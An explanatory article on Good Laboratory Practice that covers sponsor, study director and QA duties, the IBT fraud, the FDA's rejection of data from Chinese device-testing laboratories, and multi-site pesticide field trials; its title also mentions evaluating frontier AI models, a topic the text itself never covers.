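# Sponsors, contract laboratories and multi-site studies under Good Laboratory Practice, and the outside evaluation of frontier AI models

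## Who is responsible for what in a Good Laboratory Practice study

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for laboratories that test the safety of chemicals, pesticides, medicines and similar products. It governs how people plan, perform, monitor, record, archive and report a study, but not which tests they run or what result would make a product safe. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted the international text, the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, in 1981 and revised it in 1997. The revised text, published as OECD (1998), is still current.

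GLP applies to "non-clinical" studies, meaning studies without human subjects, that companies submit to regulators to register or license a product. The work may take place in a laboratory, a greenhouse or a field. In the development of a medicine, GLP covers a fairly narrow stage. TDR's *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Handbook* (2001) places GLP studies after the search for promising compounds, which no regulatory standard covers, and before trials in people, which follow a separate standard called Good Clinical Practice. TDR is a tropical disease research programme that the World Health Organization (WHO) runs with the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme.

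The US Food and Drug Administration published GLP regulations in 1976, and the expert group that the OECD established in 1978 worked from them. When the WHO later wanted guidance for laboratories in developing countries, its advisers recommended the OECD text to avoid having two international standards.

### Why countries accept each other's data

A company that sells one chemical in thirty countries faces thirty regulators. If each insisted on tests from its own laboratories, the industry would pay for the same animal study many times. To address this, the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) founded the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system. The Decision requires a country to accept safety data from another participating country if the laboratory followed both the OECD Test Guidelines and the Principles of GLP. It also recommends, in a non-binding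 part, that countries apply both in their own testing.

The Test Guidelines are a collection of more than 160 agreed methods. They explain how to run particular kinds of test, which GLP does not. National authorities, rather than either text, decide which tests a company must supply.

Acceptance means that the regulator must consider the study in its assessment. The OECD calls this "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere", but each country interprets the results for itself, so two regulators can reach different decisions about the same product from the same rat study.

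For this to work, a regulator has to trust laboratories that its own staff have never visited. A 1989 OECD act therefore requires each country to check its laboratories through inspections and study audits, which compare the records of a study with its report. Each country must also designate an authority for this task, called the monitoring authority, and require laboratory management to declare, where applicable, that a study followed GLP. If a country does all this, the others must recognise its assurance that test data came from a GLP-compliant study.

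OECD experts also check the monitoring authorities, visiting each national programme in rounds of about ten years. They visited Switzerland in November 2024, and the Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals reported in its *GLP-Newsletter 2025* that the OECD's working group on GLP approved the evaluation the following April and found no deviations from the guidelines. According to the OECD's list of participating countries, nobody has to accept data from a country that has not passed an evaluation. The OECD also requires acceptance only for the kinds of product that the national programme covers, so a country that monitors only pesticide laboratories cannot expect others to accept its studies of medicines.

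Seven countries outside the OECD take part in its Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system as full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimated that all the OECD's work on chemicals saves more than EUR 309 million a year, though some other OECD publications credit that sum to MAD alone. The OECD's web page *Chemical safety and biosafety* now gives a figure of about EUR 410 million for MAD. These are the OECD's estimates of the value of its own programme, and they are better evidence of the scale of the savings than of the exact amount.

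### One toxicity study from commission to submission

A company that wants to register a new weedkiller might need a study in which rats eat the substance in their feed for ninety days.

The company is the sponsor, the term for any entity that commissions, supports or submits a safety study. A company that submits a study somebody else ordered is therefore also a sponsor. *Sponsor*, a guidance page from the Research Quality Association, explains that a sponsor may belong to the same organisation as the laboratory. This company has no animal laboratory, so it hires a contract research organisation (CRO), which performs studies for a fee.

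The CRO's laboratory is the test facility, which means the people, premises and units that the study needs. Its management must provide enough qualified staff and suitable equipment, and must approve the standard operating procedures, which are written instructions for routine work such as calibrating a balance or labelling a sample. Management also keeps the master schedule, which lists all the facility's studies and shows the workload and the progress of each. Before the study starts, management must appoint one person as study director.

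The OECD defines the study director as the "single point of study control", responsible for the overall conduct of the study and for its final report. The director is a named individual, not a department or the firm. If the CRO sends blood samples to another laboratory, a principal investigator there may act for the study director on that phase, but the director remains responsible for the whole study.

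Quality assurance (QA) is a separate group of staff who inspect whether studies follow GLP. They answer directly to the facility's management, and nobody may inspect a study in which he or she takes part. (When several sites share a study, one QA unit takes the lead.)

The sponsor now ships a batch of the weedkiller, which becomes the test item. The facility must know its batch number, purity, composition and stability, and must store it away from the animals to prevent contamination. Because the rats will eat it mixed into feed, somebody also has to establish that the mixture is even, has the intended concentration and does not break down. If nobody does, this counts as a deviation from GLP. The study director must then disclose the deviation in the final report and assess its effect on the study's validity, according to the OECD's list of frequently asked questions, last updated in August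 2026. The facility keeps a sample of each batch for later analysis.

The next step is the study plan, which sets the aims and methods in advance. It names the sponsor, facility and study director, identifies the test item, and gives the choice of animals, dose levels, schedule of measurements, statistical methods and a list of the records to keep. QA staff verify that the plan contains what GLP requires. The study officially begins on the day the study director signs the plan.

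New rats stay in isolation until staff have assessed their health, then get time to adjust before the first dose. After that, the rules are mostly about records. Whoever takes a measurement records it immediately and signs or initials the entry with the date. These original records are the raw data. A technician who corrects a body weight must leave the old figure readable and give the reason for the change.

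GLP distinguishes two kinds of departure from the study plan. If the study director decides to add a blood test in week eight, that is an amendment, an intended change that the director justifies and signs before it becomes part of the plan. If a technician forgets a weighing, that is a deviation. Staff record it, and the director assesses how much it affects the study and corrects what can be corrected. QA staff inspect individual studies, processes that many studies share, or the facility as a whole, and promptly report the results in writing to management and the study director.

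At the end of the study, the study director writes or assembles the final report, which describes the methods, presents and discusses the results, and identifies where the records will be kept. QA staff compare the report with the raw data and add a signed statement that lists their inspections and the dates on which they reported them. The study director then signs and dates the report, accepting responsibility for the validity of the data and declaring how far the study complied with GLP. A study may comply only in part, as long as the director makes clear which parts did not comply.

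After this the report is closed, and only the study director can correct an error, by issuing a signed amendment that gives the reason. Under the OECD's guidance of August 2026, an amendment should show both the original passage and the changed one, and QA staff must inspect it and sign a new statement. Reformatting the report to suit a regulator does not count as an amendment.

When a study stops early, the study director must amend the study plan to explain the termination, and the facility updates the study's entry in its master schedule. Some monitoring authorities also expect a summary of the key findings up to that point.

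The facility keeps the plan, raw data, samples and report in its archive for as long as the relevant authorities require. This period differs between countries, and the OECD does not expect them to harmonise it. The sponsor receives the report and sends it, with the other reports in its application, to the receiving authority, the regulator that decides on the product. A different body may inspect laboratories. In Canada, the pesticide regulator, the PMRA, receives the studies, while the Standards Council of Canada monitors the test facilities and charges them a fee.

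### The sponsor's duties

The Principles assign very little to the sponsor because the experts who revised them in 1995 and 1996 could not agree on whether to include a separate section on sponsors, or on what it should contain. Their chairman recommended a separate document instead. A task group with members from eight countries met in Lisbon in January 1997 to work on it, and the OECD's GLP panel endorsed the draft that March. The resulting document, the OECD's *The Role and Responsibilities of the Sponsor* (1998), is No. 11 in the GLP series and the first labelled "Advisory Document".

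The Principles are an annex to a Council decision, and a laboratory that breaks them risks its standing in the national programme. Document No. 11 instead gives advice, using "should", on current practice and on how the panel reads the Principles. A series list in OECD (2022) still included the 1998 version of Document No. 11.

Document No. 11 distinguishes duties that the Principles state outright from duties that follow from the sponsor's position. The explicit ones are few:

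- When the sponsor supplies the test item, it must work out with the facility a way to verify the identity of what arrives. The OECD added this in the 1997 revision to prevent mix-ups.
- The sponsor must approve the study plan, but only where the law of the country in which the study takes place demands it.
- If the laboratory or a contracted archive goes out of business without a legal successor, its archive passes to the sponsors of the studies. Each sponsor then has to arrange proper storage for the plans, raw data, specimens, samples and reports.

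The other explicit mentions of the sponsor only require the laboratory to give the sponsor's name and address in the study plan and the final report, and place no duty on the sponsor.

The sponsor's implicit duties matter more. They arise because the sponsor usually starts the study and submits the results to the regulator. A sponsor should understand the Principles, especially what they require of the facility's management and the study director. It should make sure that the laboratory can comply with GLP and knows that this study falls under it. The laboratory needs to know this because a CRO may also do work outside GLP, and nobody can add a missing study plan or QA inspection afterwards.

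The sponsor should also tell the laboratory about any known risks the test item poses to health or the environment, and what protection staff need. When a substance is new, usually only the sponsor knows this.

Either the sponsor or the laboratory can characterise the test item, that is, establish exactly what it is. The final report should mention if the sponsor did this work, and if it withheld the data from the laboratory. GLP allows some secrecy about a product's composition, as long as the regulator can see that information was withheld. If the sponsor characterises the test item outside GLP, regulators in some countries may reject the study.

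When several studies go to a regulator in one package, the sponsor is responsible for the integrity of that package, and the reports in it must be the unaltered final reports.

### Scientific validity and the decision to submit

Under the last paragraph of Document No. 11, the study director, not the sponsor, is ultimately responsible for a study's scientific validity. The sponsor is responsible for deciding, based on the results, whether to apply to register the chemical.

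Suppose the rats on the highest dose of a weedkiller develop liver damage. The study director, who signs for the data, must describe the damage in the report, and the sponsor may not edit the report afterwards. The sponsor, which has money at stake, decides whether to drop the product or go ahead and let the regulator weigh the finding. The study director has no say in that decision.

The study director is responsible for the whole study even when the sponsor arranges part of the work itself. If the sponsor hires a subcontractor directly to analyse tissue samples, for instance, the study director still answers for the subcontractor's raw data. Regulators can therefore easily identify the one person responsible, but a study director may have to answer for a laboratory that he or she did not choose.

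Some countries require the sponsor to approve the study plan. Document No. 11 gives a legal reason, to do with responsibility for the validity of test data, but this is hard to reconcile with the rule that the study director alone is responsible for validity. The document also neither permits nor forbids a sponsor to leave one unfavourable study out of a package. It describes the sponsor's choice as whether to submit a chemical, and its rule on the integrity of the package is about whether reports have been altered, not whether the set is complete. A duty to submit every study would have to come from the law on registering the product.

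### Why the laboratory's word is not enough

Under Document No. 11, sponsors "cannot rely solely on the assurances" of the laboratories they hire and must take an active part in confirming that a study complied with GLP.

Each assurance that accompanies a report comes from inside the test facility. The study director works there, the QA staff answer to its management, and the same management issues the declaration of compliance. These people may all be honest and competent, but none of them is independent of the company that sells the study. The sponsor, however, loses heavily from a bad study because its application depends on the results.

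The OECD suggests two ways for a sponsor to check a laboratory. The sponsor can examine the laboratory's premises, equipment, procedures and staff before the study and again while it runs, with more effort for longer and more complex studies. It can also ask the monitoring authority about the laboratory's current GLP status. Many authorities publish details of the facilities in their programmes, and some issue certificates, though GLP does not require them to. A good status is useful evidence about a laboratory in general but weaker evidence about any one study, because an inspector may never have looked at that study.

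A drawback of closer supervision is that it gives the paying customer a regular presence in the laboratory. OECD Document No. 21 later addressed the influence that sponsors can exert, and the Japan Society of Quality Assurance (2022) published a bilingual edition of it.

### What the monitoring authority may see

A sponsor's contract with a CRO normally contains a confidentiality clause, because the study may reveal the composition of an unreleased product. Document No. 11 states in a footnote that such clauses do not restrict the monitoring authority, which has access to all data a GLP facility produces.

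An inspector auditing a study has to compare the report with the raw data, so a private contract must not be able to block access to those records. If it could, the sponsor and the laboratory could decide between them which studies the state was able to check, and foreign regulators would have no reason to trust the result. The access belongs to a public authority and does not open the data to competitors or the public.

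Under the 1989 act, a country with good reason may ask another for information about the GLP compliance of a laboratory there, including about a single study. A regulator that doubts a report it has received can request a study audit, and if the audit shows that the report needs correcting, the regulator can press the sponsor to get it amended.

The OECD asks inspectors to limit their use of the QA staff's internal reports. Inspectors may look at the reports to check whether QA does its job, and some authorities occasionally read them to see whether management acted on serious problems. Inspectors must not use them as an easy way to find a laboratory's faults. The OECD gives no reason for this in its list of questions, but a likely reason is that QA staff would write less frankly if each criticism could be used as evidence against their employer.

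Countries also share inspection results. The Irish National Accreditation Board (INAB), Ireland's monitoring authority, reports the outcome of its inspections to the OECD, the European Commission and all the other GLP monitoring authorities, according to INAB's *Good Laboratory Practice*. A finding against one laboratory can therefore reach the regulators of every country where its customers have submitted studies.

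## Two failures of contract laboratories and their consequences for sponsors

A sponsor that hires an unreliable contract laboratory may find, years later, that regulators no longer accept its studies. The sponsor then has to pay another laboratory to repeat them, which may delay a new product. Two cases from the United States show this. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) failed in the 1970s, before the country had GLP rules. The second case began in 2024, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted against Chinese laboratories that test medical devices and whose work was subject to GLP.

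### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Joseph Calandra founded IBT in 1953, and the chemical company Nalco bought it in 1966. The laboratory, in Northbrook, Illinois, employed about 350 people and at its height performed more than a third of all toxicology testing in the United States. Its customers made medicines, pesticides and industrial chemicals. They included Monsanto; Syntex, which made the arthritis drug Naprosyn; and Mobay, an American pesticide maker owned by Bayer.

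In 1976 an FDA scientist grew suspicious of a long rat study that IBT had done on Naprosyn, and inspectors went to Northbrook. The FDA, Canadian regulators and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, then compared the reports of IBT's earlier studies with the raw data, where raw data still existed. By the most commonly cited count, auditors examined 867 studies and found 618 (71 per cent) invalid.

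IBT's customers had received finished reports that looked much like those from other laboratories. No GLP rule yet required laboratories to archive raw data, keep a master schedule or employ QA staff. A sponsor that wanted to see the records behind a report had to negotiate for access, and regulators did not ask whether it had done so.

How much the sponsors knew is harder to establish. The best evidence concerns Monsanto. Paul Wright, a Monsanto toxicologist, went to work at IBT in the early 1970s and later returned to Monsanto. At IBT he worked on a rat study of trichlorocarbanilide (TCC), a germ-killing ingredient that Monsanto sold for use in soap. Monsanto has described itself as a victim of the fraud, and prosecutors did not charge the company. But at least one of its employees had first-hand knowledge of IBT's animal rooms. This does not show what IBT's other customers knew.

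In 1981 a federal grand jury indicted Calandra, Wright and two managers in IBT's toxicology department, Moreno Keplinger and James Plank. The charges of fraud and false statements concerned Naprosyn, TCC and two Mobay pesticides, Sencor and Nemacur. The judge declared a mistrial for Calandra because of his health. In October 1983 the jury convicted the other three, who received sentences of six months to about a year. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 1985.

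The sponsors had to replace the missing evidence at their own expense. American pesticide law lets the EPA demand new data from the company that holds a registration, and suspend the registration if the company fails to deliver. The EPA reviewed the affected pesticides and required new studies where an invalid one had been important. Monsanto, for example, had to replace IBT's studies of its weedkiller glyphosate. A lifetime feeding study in rats takes about two years, plus the time needed to examine the tissues and write the report. Most of the affected pesticides stayed on sale during the retesting, so the public also bore some of the risk.

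### What the United States then required of sponsors

The FDA proposed its GLP regulations in 1976, and they took effect in 1979. The EPA issued its own version for pesticides in 1983. Most of the provisions concern the laboratory, but a few bind the sponsor directly.

The first is 21 CFR 58.10, in the FDA's regulations. When a sponsor uses a consulting laboratory, contractor or grantee for an analysis or other service in a study meant for the FDA, it must tell that organisation that the work is part of a non-clinical study that has to follow GLP. Suppose a company runs a rat study in its own laboratory and sends the blood samples out for analysis. The outside laboratory may handle thousands of routine samples a week under no particular rules. Unless somebody tells it that these samples are different, it may discard instrument records that an inspector will later want to see. The OECD advises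 sponsors to tell laboratories this, and the FDA legally requires it. But the duty is only to notify, so a sponsor can meet it with one sentence in a contract and never check whether the laboratory follows GLP.

Under a related provision, 21 CFR 58.217, a sponsor that suspends or dismisses a laboratory from a study supporting an application already before the FDA must notify the agency in writing within 15 working days and give its reasons. A sponsor therefore cannot move to another laboratory without telling the FDA what went wrong at the first.

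The EPA's rule on compliance statements, 40 CFR 160.12, goes further. Anyone who submits a covered study with an application must include a "true and correct" statement, signed by the applicant, the sponsor and the study director. The statement must take one of three forms:

- The study followed the EPA's GLP standards.
- The study departed from them, in which case the statement describes every difference in detail.
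- The person submitting the study did not sponsor or conduct it, and does not know whether it followed the standards.

The applicant and the sponsor are often the same company. They differ when, for instance, one firm buys a product from another and submits the earlier owner's studies. The third form exists for such cases. Under 40 CFR 160.17, a false statement can lead the EPA to refuse or cancel a registration, and can also result in civil penalties or criminal prosecution.

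The IBT case shows why this rule is useful. A sponsor can no longer just forward a report, because someone at the company has to sign for how the laboratory did the work. But the signature does not prove that anyone checked, since a sponsor that has never visited the laboratory can still sign the first form, relying on the study director's word. For medicines, the FDA asks for a statement that each study complied with GLP, or a brief reason why it did not, but does not require the same three signatures.

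Swidersky finds in *Quality Assurance and Good Lab Practice* that the FDA's regulations rely more on the sponsor than the OECD Principles do. The United States does not require laboratories to hold any accreditation or certificate for GLP work, so the sponsor must make sure that a laboratory complies. The sponsor must also approve the protocol, the American term for the study plan. The FDA's regulations do not mention sponsor audits of the laboratory, but according to Swidersky the agency expects them.

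### The FDA and the device laboratories

Devices such as catheters and surgical staples touch living tissue, and their makers have to show that the materials do no harm. Laboratories put an extract of the device on cells to see whether it kills them (a cytotoxicity test), expose guinea pigs to the extract to see whether they develop a skin allergy, or implant pieces of the material in rabbit muscle. Many device makers buy these tests from outside laboratories.

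FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), a letter to the device industry dated 20 February, reported that a growing number of contract laboratories, including many in China and India, were fabricating data, copying them from other companies' submissions or producing data that were unreliable in other ways. It reminded device makers that they must assess the laboratories they hire, verify all results independently before submitting them, and look for results that are "improbable or impossible on their face" or that do not fit what they know about the device. The FDA encouraged companies to use laboratories accredited under ASCA, its voluntary scheme for device testing, but added that this does not replace their own assessment of the data.

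Lenz and Mullen (2024), in the FDA law blog post *Bad Labs! Bad Labs?*, complained that the letter gave companies little new information they could use. The letter's title referred to fraud, but its text did not describe what the fraud looked like, although a description might have helped companies recognise a bad laboratory. The FDA did not name any laboratories either.

FDA inspectors soon visited two of them, arriving at Mid-Link in Tianjin on 26 February and at the Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute of Soochow University (SDWH) in Suzhou on 6 March. On 10 September 2024 the agency sent each a warning letter, its formal notice of serious violations. FDA's *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024) mainly criticized study directors and QA staff for letting improbable data into final reports. FDA's *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024) described missing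 raw data, duplicated results and a QA unit that reported its findings too late to be of use.

The FDA also compared the laboratories' reports with one another. On 30 December 2024 it wrote to Mid-Link about cytotoxicity results that were identical or nearly identical on different dates, and about sets of guinea pig weights repeated across groups. A study of a surgical staple product in pigs also contained implausible weight gains and bleeding assessments. The agency asked Mid-Link to explain the data, why its own controls had missed them, how its procedures had allowed them, whether other studies were affected, and why the FDA should trust anything else from the laboratory. Mid-Link replied that it had opened an investigation and would hire an outside expert. On 26 February 2025 the FDA answered that the reply addressed none of the five points. It declined a meeting for the time being and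 rejected all study data from the laboratory until Mid-Link had dealt with the problems (FDA, 2025).

MedTech Dive reported that the FDA published a similar finding on SDWH on 22 May 2025, after seeing "highly improbable" guinea pig data. The FDA announced both rejections together.

Inspectors visited a third laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei, also in Suzhou, in January 2025, and the FDA sent it a warning letter that June. On 12 June 2026, the FDA rejected all of its data too (FDA, 2026). The laboratory had attributed some of the anomalies to a pathologist who had since resigned. The FDA replied that the study director had also signed the records, and that under the regulations the study director and QA staff are also responsible for the data. CCIC Huatongwei had offered some documents from SDWH in its defence, but the FDA did not consider them reliable.

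The FDA updated its notice on 25 June 2026, according to Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026). In July 2026 the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* listed all three laboratories and stated that the agency will reject all data from each laboratory's studies until that laboratory has adequately addressed the problems. In its June letter to CCIC Huatongwei, the FDA noted that SDWH had not yet done so.

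### What happened to the device makers

Many devices reach the American market because the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The agency cannot make that finding if the submission depends on data it does not trust. When it issued the warning letters in September 2024, the FDA announced that it did not intend to authorise any submission that needed the two laboratories' data. A company with enough other evidence might still have its device authorised. The agency was also reviewing past submissions, since some of the affected devices might already be on the market. It did not publish how many submissions were involved.

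The rejection applies to the whole laboratory. The FDA reasons that if a laboratory has copied or invented some results, it has no reason to believe the others. A device maker therefore loses its study even if that study was sound, and nothing it did for that study could have prevented this. A sponsor thus runs the risk that its study will be rejected because of what the laboratory did in studies for other customers.

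Sponsors that let studies under way at Mid-Link run to the end would have paid for data that the FDA had already refused, and they may not have realised this. Mid-Link told the agency that it would go on serving its current customers under existing contracts, and the FDA answered in a footnote that it would have the same concerns about those studies.

A company's next step depended on its submission. Lachman Consultants recalled in *Two Chinese Testing Labs Come Under Serious FDA Scrutiny* (2025) that when the FDA had doubts about clinical or bioequivalence testing (tests of whether two versions of a medicine act alike), companies had to repeat the studies at other CROs or justify the reliability of their existing results. The FDA has made clear that a device maker remains responsible for the accuracy of its submission when it hires an outside laboratory, so the device maker initially bears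 the cost of a new test.

The two cases hurt sponsors differently. Most of IBT's customers had products on sale and could keep selling them while they replaced the studies. A device maker waiting for authorisation cannot sell the device until the new data arrive, which may be hard on a small company with one product.

### What a sponsor could have detected

Sponsors usually audit a contract laboratory before and during a study, as the OECD suggests, and again when they receive the draft report. The sponsor's own QA staff or a consultant does the audits. The OECD also wants the sponsor to ensure good communication between its representatives and the study director, the QA staff and the laboratory's management, so that the sponsor learns of problems before it receives the report.

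A sponsor choosing IBT in 1970 could not check its GLP compliance status, because there was no GLP programme. A device maker choosing Mid-Link or SDWH in 2023 was not much better off, because the United States does not certify laboratories and China does not take part fully in the OECD's system for accepting each other's data. No authority that the OECD had evaluated vouched for either laboratory under that system. The FDA issued a general warning in February 2024 but did not name the two laboratories until that September.

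A sponsor could have learnt more by asking the laboratory itself. At the end of an inspection, FDA investigators give the laboratory a list of their observations, called a Form 483. CCIC Huatongwei received its list on 14 January 2025, five months before the warning letter and seventeen months before the FDA rejected its data. A sponsor that asked for the form that spring, or required it in the contract, could have moved its study to another laboratory.

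An ordinary tour of IBT before a study began would have revealed a good deal. One of its animal rooms flooded so often that staff called it "the Swamp". An experienced toxicologist would have doubted a study in that room without seeing any raw data.

At the device laboratories, the equivalent signs were in the paperwork. FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025) reports that 14 of the 26 studies that inspectors asked about were missing from the master schedule, which nobody had updated for months and did not name the study directors or sponsors. The archive held at least 30 unlabelled boxes of records from different studies, and up to eight employees needed more than two hours to find the records of eight studies. Any customer could have asked to see the archive and the file of a finished study. The laboratory might have refused because the file belonged to another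 customer, but it could have shown the master schedule with the names covered.

The FDA also found that Mid-Link's master schedule was incomplete. This fault is harder to notice, because a visitor cannot tell from a list which studies it leaves out. A sponsor that already had a study there could at least have checked that its own study was listed.

A sponsor's audit while the animals are still in the laboratory catches problems that don't appear in the final report. At Mid-Link, the bandages holding test patches against the guinea pigs' skin had come off some of the animals, and nobody had recorded it. If a patch has fallen off, a finding of no skin reaction means little. At CCIC Huatongwei, the FDA found guinea pigs without water bottles. It also found that in two ongoing studies, 22 of 30 and 24 of 30 animals weighed less than the protocol's 300-gram minimum. An auditor who weighed a few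 animals on the first day would have found that some were underweight.

A laboratory usually knows when a customer is coming to audit it. CCIC Huatongwei heard about the FDA's inspection on 27 December 2024, and its staff then added old study protocols and sample forms to an archive that had not contained them. An announced audit is more likely to reveal poor facilities and missing skills than dishonesty. A foreign sponsor's auditor would also need to read the laboratory's original documents, several of which the FDA could not assess because they were not in English.

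Some faults were visible in documents that the sponsor already held. CCIC Huatongwei's reports on implants in muscle lacked the signature of the pathologist who had examined the tissue. Mid-Link's rabbits showed almost no change in temperature during fever tests. In several of Mid-Link's studies, many animals had gained exactly 0.5 grams between two weighings, which a sponsor could have seen by reading the recorded weights. When inspectors asked, the company's president and a study director agreed that such uniform gains were not possible.

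The dates in the QA statement were another clue. In one SDWH study, QA staff looked at the protocol on 6 July 2022 and at a procedure on 21 July. According to the FDA, they reported on both on 28 July, the day the study director signed the final report. A sponsor who compared those dates would have seen that QA reported too late for anyone to correct anything and so had no influence on the study.

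Other faults appeared only when somebody compared the report with the raw data. SDWH ran six replicates in its cytotoxicity tests, but the technician selected five for the analysis and the report mentioned five. The laboratory archived the readings on transcribed paper forms that matched the report, and only the instrument's electronic file showed the sixth reading. At CCIC Huatongwei, somebody had photocopied the daily observation sheets for a 13-week study, so the sponsor could have seen identical slash marks and signatures from week to week if it had asked for the sheets.

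This check would probably have been the most useful one at IBT as well, since federal auditors found the invalid studies by comparing reports with raw data. It is also expensive. Lenz and Mullen note that device firms of all sizes struggle to maintain the facilities and specialist knowledge for this kind of testing, and a firm without a toxicologist to run a test may also have nobody qualified to audit it.

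Sometimes the sponsor was part of the problem. After one SDWH study, the sponsor asked for the final report to name a different test plastic from the one recorded in the protocol, the sample form and the raw data. According to the FDA, the two plastics look so different that nobody could confuse them. SDWH issued the report without explaining the change, and its QA staff did not object. The study director should have insisted on a documented reason, but the sponsor was also at fault because it knew which plastic it had sent.

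SDWH also discovered duplicated data in its own cytotoxicity reports. By 13 March 2024 it had not amended the reports, and the FDA could not determine whether SDWH had told the companies whose devices were involved. A contract can require a laboratory to report such a discovery at once, but the sponsor still depends on the laboratory to do so.

**Data copied between customers.** None of these checks would reliably have caught results that a laboratory copied from another company's study. In nine guinea pig studies at CCIC Huatongwei, under four study directors, the FDA found six pages of records that somebody had photocopied from one study to another, including the technicians' signatures. Each sponsor would have seen a complete and plausible set of pages, and would have needed a competitor's confidential file to find the copying. The FDA conceded in its February 2024 letter that individual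 companies may find it difficult to know about such copying. The agency could find it because it receives submissions from many companies and can compare their reports.

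## A pesticide residue trial run at many sites

Before a regulator allows farmers to spray a new weedkiller on wheat, it needs to know how much of the chemical remains in the grain. The manufacturer pays for a residue trial to measure this. Workers spray plots of wheat in several regions, harvest samples, freeze them and send them to a laboratory for analysis. A contract laboratory can run a ninety-day rat study in one building, but a residue trial needs farmland in several places, so the study director cannot be present at every spraying.

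### Why field trials were difficult for GLP

GLP inspectors gained most of their early experience in toxicology laboratories, because regulators considered toxicology the most important kind of testing for human health and the first problems to come to light mostly involved it. Field trials differ so much from this work that the OECD wrote separate guidance for them, Document No. 6 in its GLP series. The current version, *The Application of the GLP Principles to Field Studies* (1999), covers studies with experimental work outside the usual laboratory, such as on plots of land, in outdoor ponds or in greenhouses. In some of these studies, a processing plant also turns treated tomatoes into juice or paste, which a laboratory then tests for the chemical.

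A field is harder to control than an animal room. A neighbour's pesticide may drift onto the plot, or the soil may contain residues from earlier years, so the OECD prefers plots that are free of interfering chemicals or have a documented history of pesticide use. The trial may also need untreated control plots and buffer zones. If a field station rents a sprayer that has no maintenance records, staff can record its condition in the study's raw data. Seasonal workers often do part of the work, and the station should keep training records for those who record data or work unsupervised, but does not need them for those who only weed under supervision. The OECD recommends indelible ink for all entries but accepts that pencil is sometimes unavoidable outdoors, as long as someone soon makes a verified copy and the records give the reason.

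Because the weather makes a fixed timetable unrealistic, the study plan can give a crop growth stage and an approximate period for spraying instead of a date. QA staff who want to watch the spraying may therefore have to travel at short notice.

The study director's position was harder to adapt. The Principles make the study director the single point of control, which assumes that he or she can see what is going on. Experts from nine countries met in Vail, Colorado, in May 1991 to work out how GLP should apply to field studies. Their chairman, David Dull, ran the EPA's Laboratory Data Integrity Program. The experts introduced the role of principal investigator, and the OECD published their guidance in 1992.

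The 1997 revision of the Principles extended this role to every study with more than one site. By then companies were also dividing up toxicology studies, for example by sending blood samples to a specialist laboratory. Another group of experts met in Horley, England, in June 2001 to write general guidance on such studies, and the OECD published the guidance the following year as Document No. 13 (OECD, 2002).

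### One study at ten sites

A multi-site study is any study with phases at more than one site. The sites can belong to the same organisation, with one department acting as a test site for another. Document No. 13 treats the work as a single study with one study plan, one study director and one final report. If a sponsor ordered a separate study from each site instead, each study would have its own director and report. Staff at every site should learn when planning begins that they are working on a single study, so that nobody runs their part as an independent one.

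In a hypothetical trial of a weedkiller on wheat, the sponsor hires a CRO as the test facility, and the CRO's management appoints the study director. Eight field stations, each a separate business in a different region, grow and spray the wheat. A separate analytical laboratory measures the residues. The trial therefore has one test facility and nine test sites. In this example, each test site has its own principal investigator and QA staff.

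| Item | Number | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Study plan | 1 | The study director approves it, with contributions from the investigators |
| Principal investigators | 9 | One for each field and one for the analytical laboratory |
| Phase reports | Up to 9 | Each investigator may write one on his or her phase |
| QA statements | 10 | One from each test site and one from the lead QA |
| Master schedule entries | 10 | One at each site, including the test facility |
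| Final report | 1 | The study director signs it |

These numbers depend on whether the analytical laboratory is also the test facility, as it is in the typical residue study that Rajashekhar describes in *Good Laboratory Practices (GLP) Multi-Site & Field Studies*. If it is, the wheat trial would have nine sites, eight investigators, nine QA statements and nine schedule entries, but still one plan and one final report.

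### Choosing the sites and the investigators

The sponsor and the test facility's management should decide together, before the study starts, whether to use several sites. Each additional site makes the study harder to design and manage, which raises the risk that something goes wrong. The OECD wants them to consider expertise, GLP status, resources and commercial viability when comparing sites. Commercial viability matters because the trial could lose a whole season if a field station went bankrupt in July.

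The facility's management approves the choice of sites. A sponsor may ask for a particular laboratory, but management must still approve it. The study director should also make sure that each site is acceptable, visiting it if necessary.

A site needs a principal investigator when the study director cannot do the job there because of distance or because the site belongs to a different organisation. OECD mentions travel time, time zones, delays caused by interpreting between languages, and the need to be in two places at once. The last of these is likely in the wheat trial if several fields reach the right growth stage in the same week. If the study director decides to supervise a nearby field personally, the study plan names the staff who work there, and the facility's management still has to arrange for QA staff to inspect the site.

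The test site's management selects the investigator, who must be able to supervise the work directly. The investigator should see a draft of the study plan, confirm that the site can do what it requires, and suggest technical changes. By signing the plan, the investigator agrees to follow both the plan and GLP. The investigator then briefs the staff, makes sure they record data accurately, protects the samples, and reports any deviations to the study director.

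Document No. 13 cites no failed studies, but some of its advice is specific enough to show what the experts in Horley worried about. The study director should send test messages to check telephone numbers and email addresses, and consider the mobile signal at rural stations. The director should also speak to each investigator directly, unless they need an interpreter. If the investigators do not all read the same language, the study plan may need translating, and someone competent then has to verify that the versions agree.

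### What the study director cannot delegate

Under the OECD's Principles, only the study director can approve the study plan, its amendments and the final report. The director must also ensure that everyone at the test facility and the distant sites follows the applicable GLP rules.

An investigator can therefore acknowledge a deviation but cannot approve an amendment. If staff at a field station want to harvest two weeks later than the plan allows, the investigator has to ask the study director to approve an amendment.

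The investigators do not sign the final report with the study director, who is therefore responsible even for measurements from fields he or she may never have visited. Document No. 13 allows the director to base the accompanying statement on GLP compliance "partly on written assurances" from the investigators.

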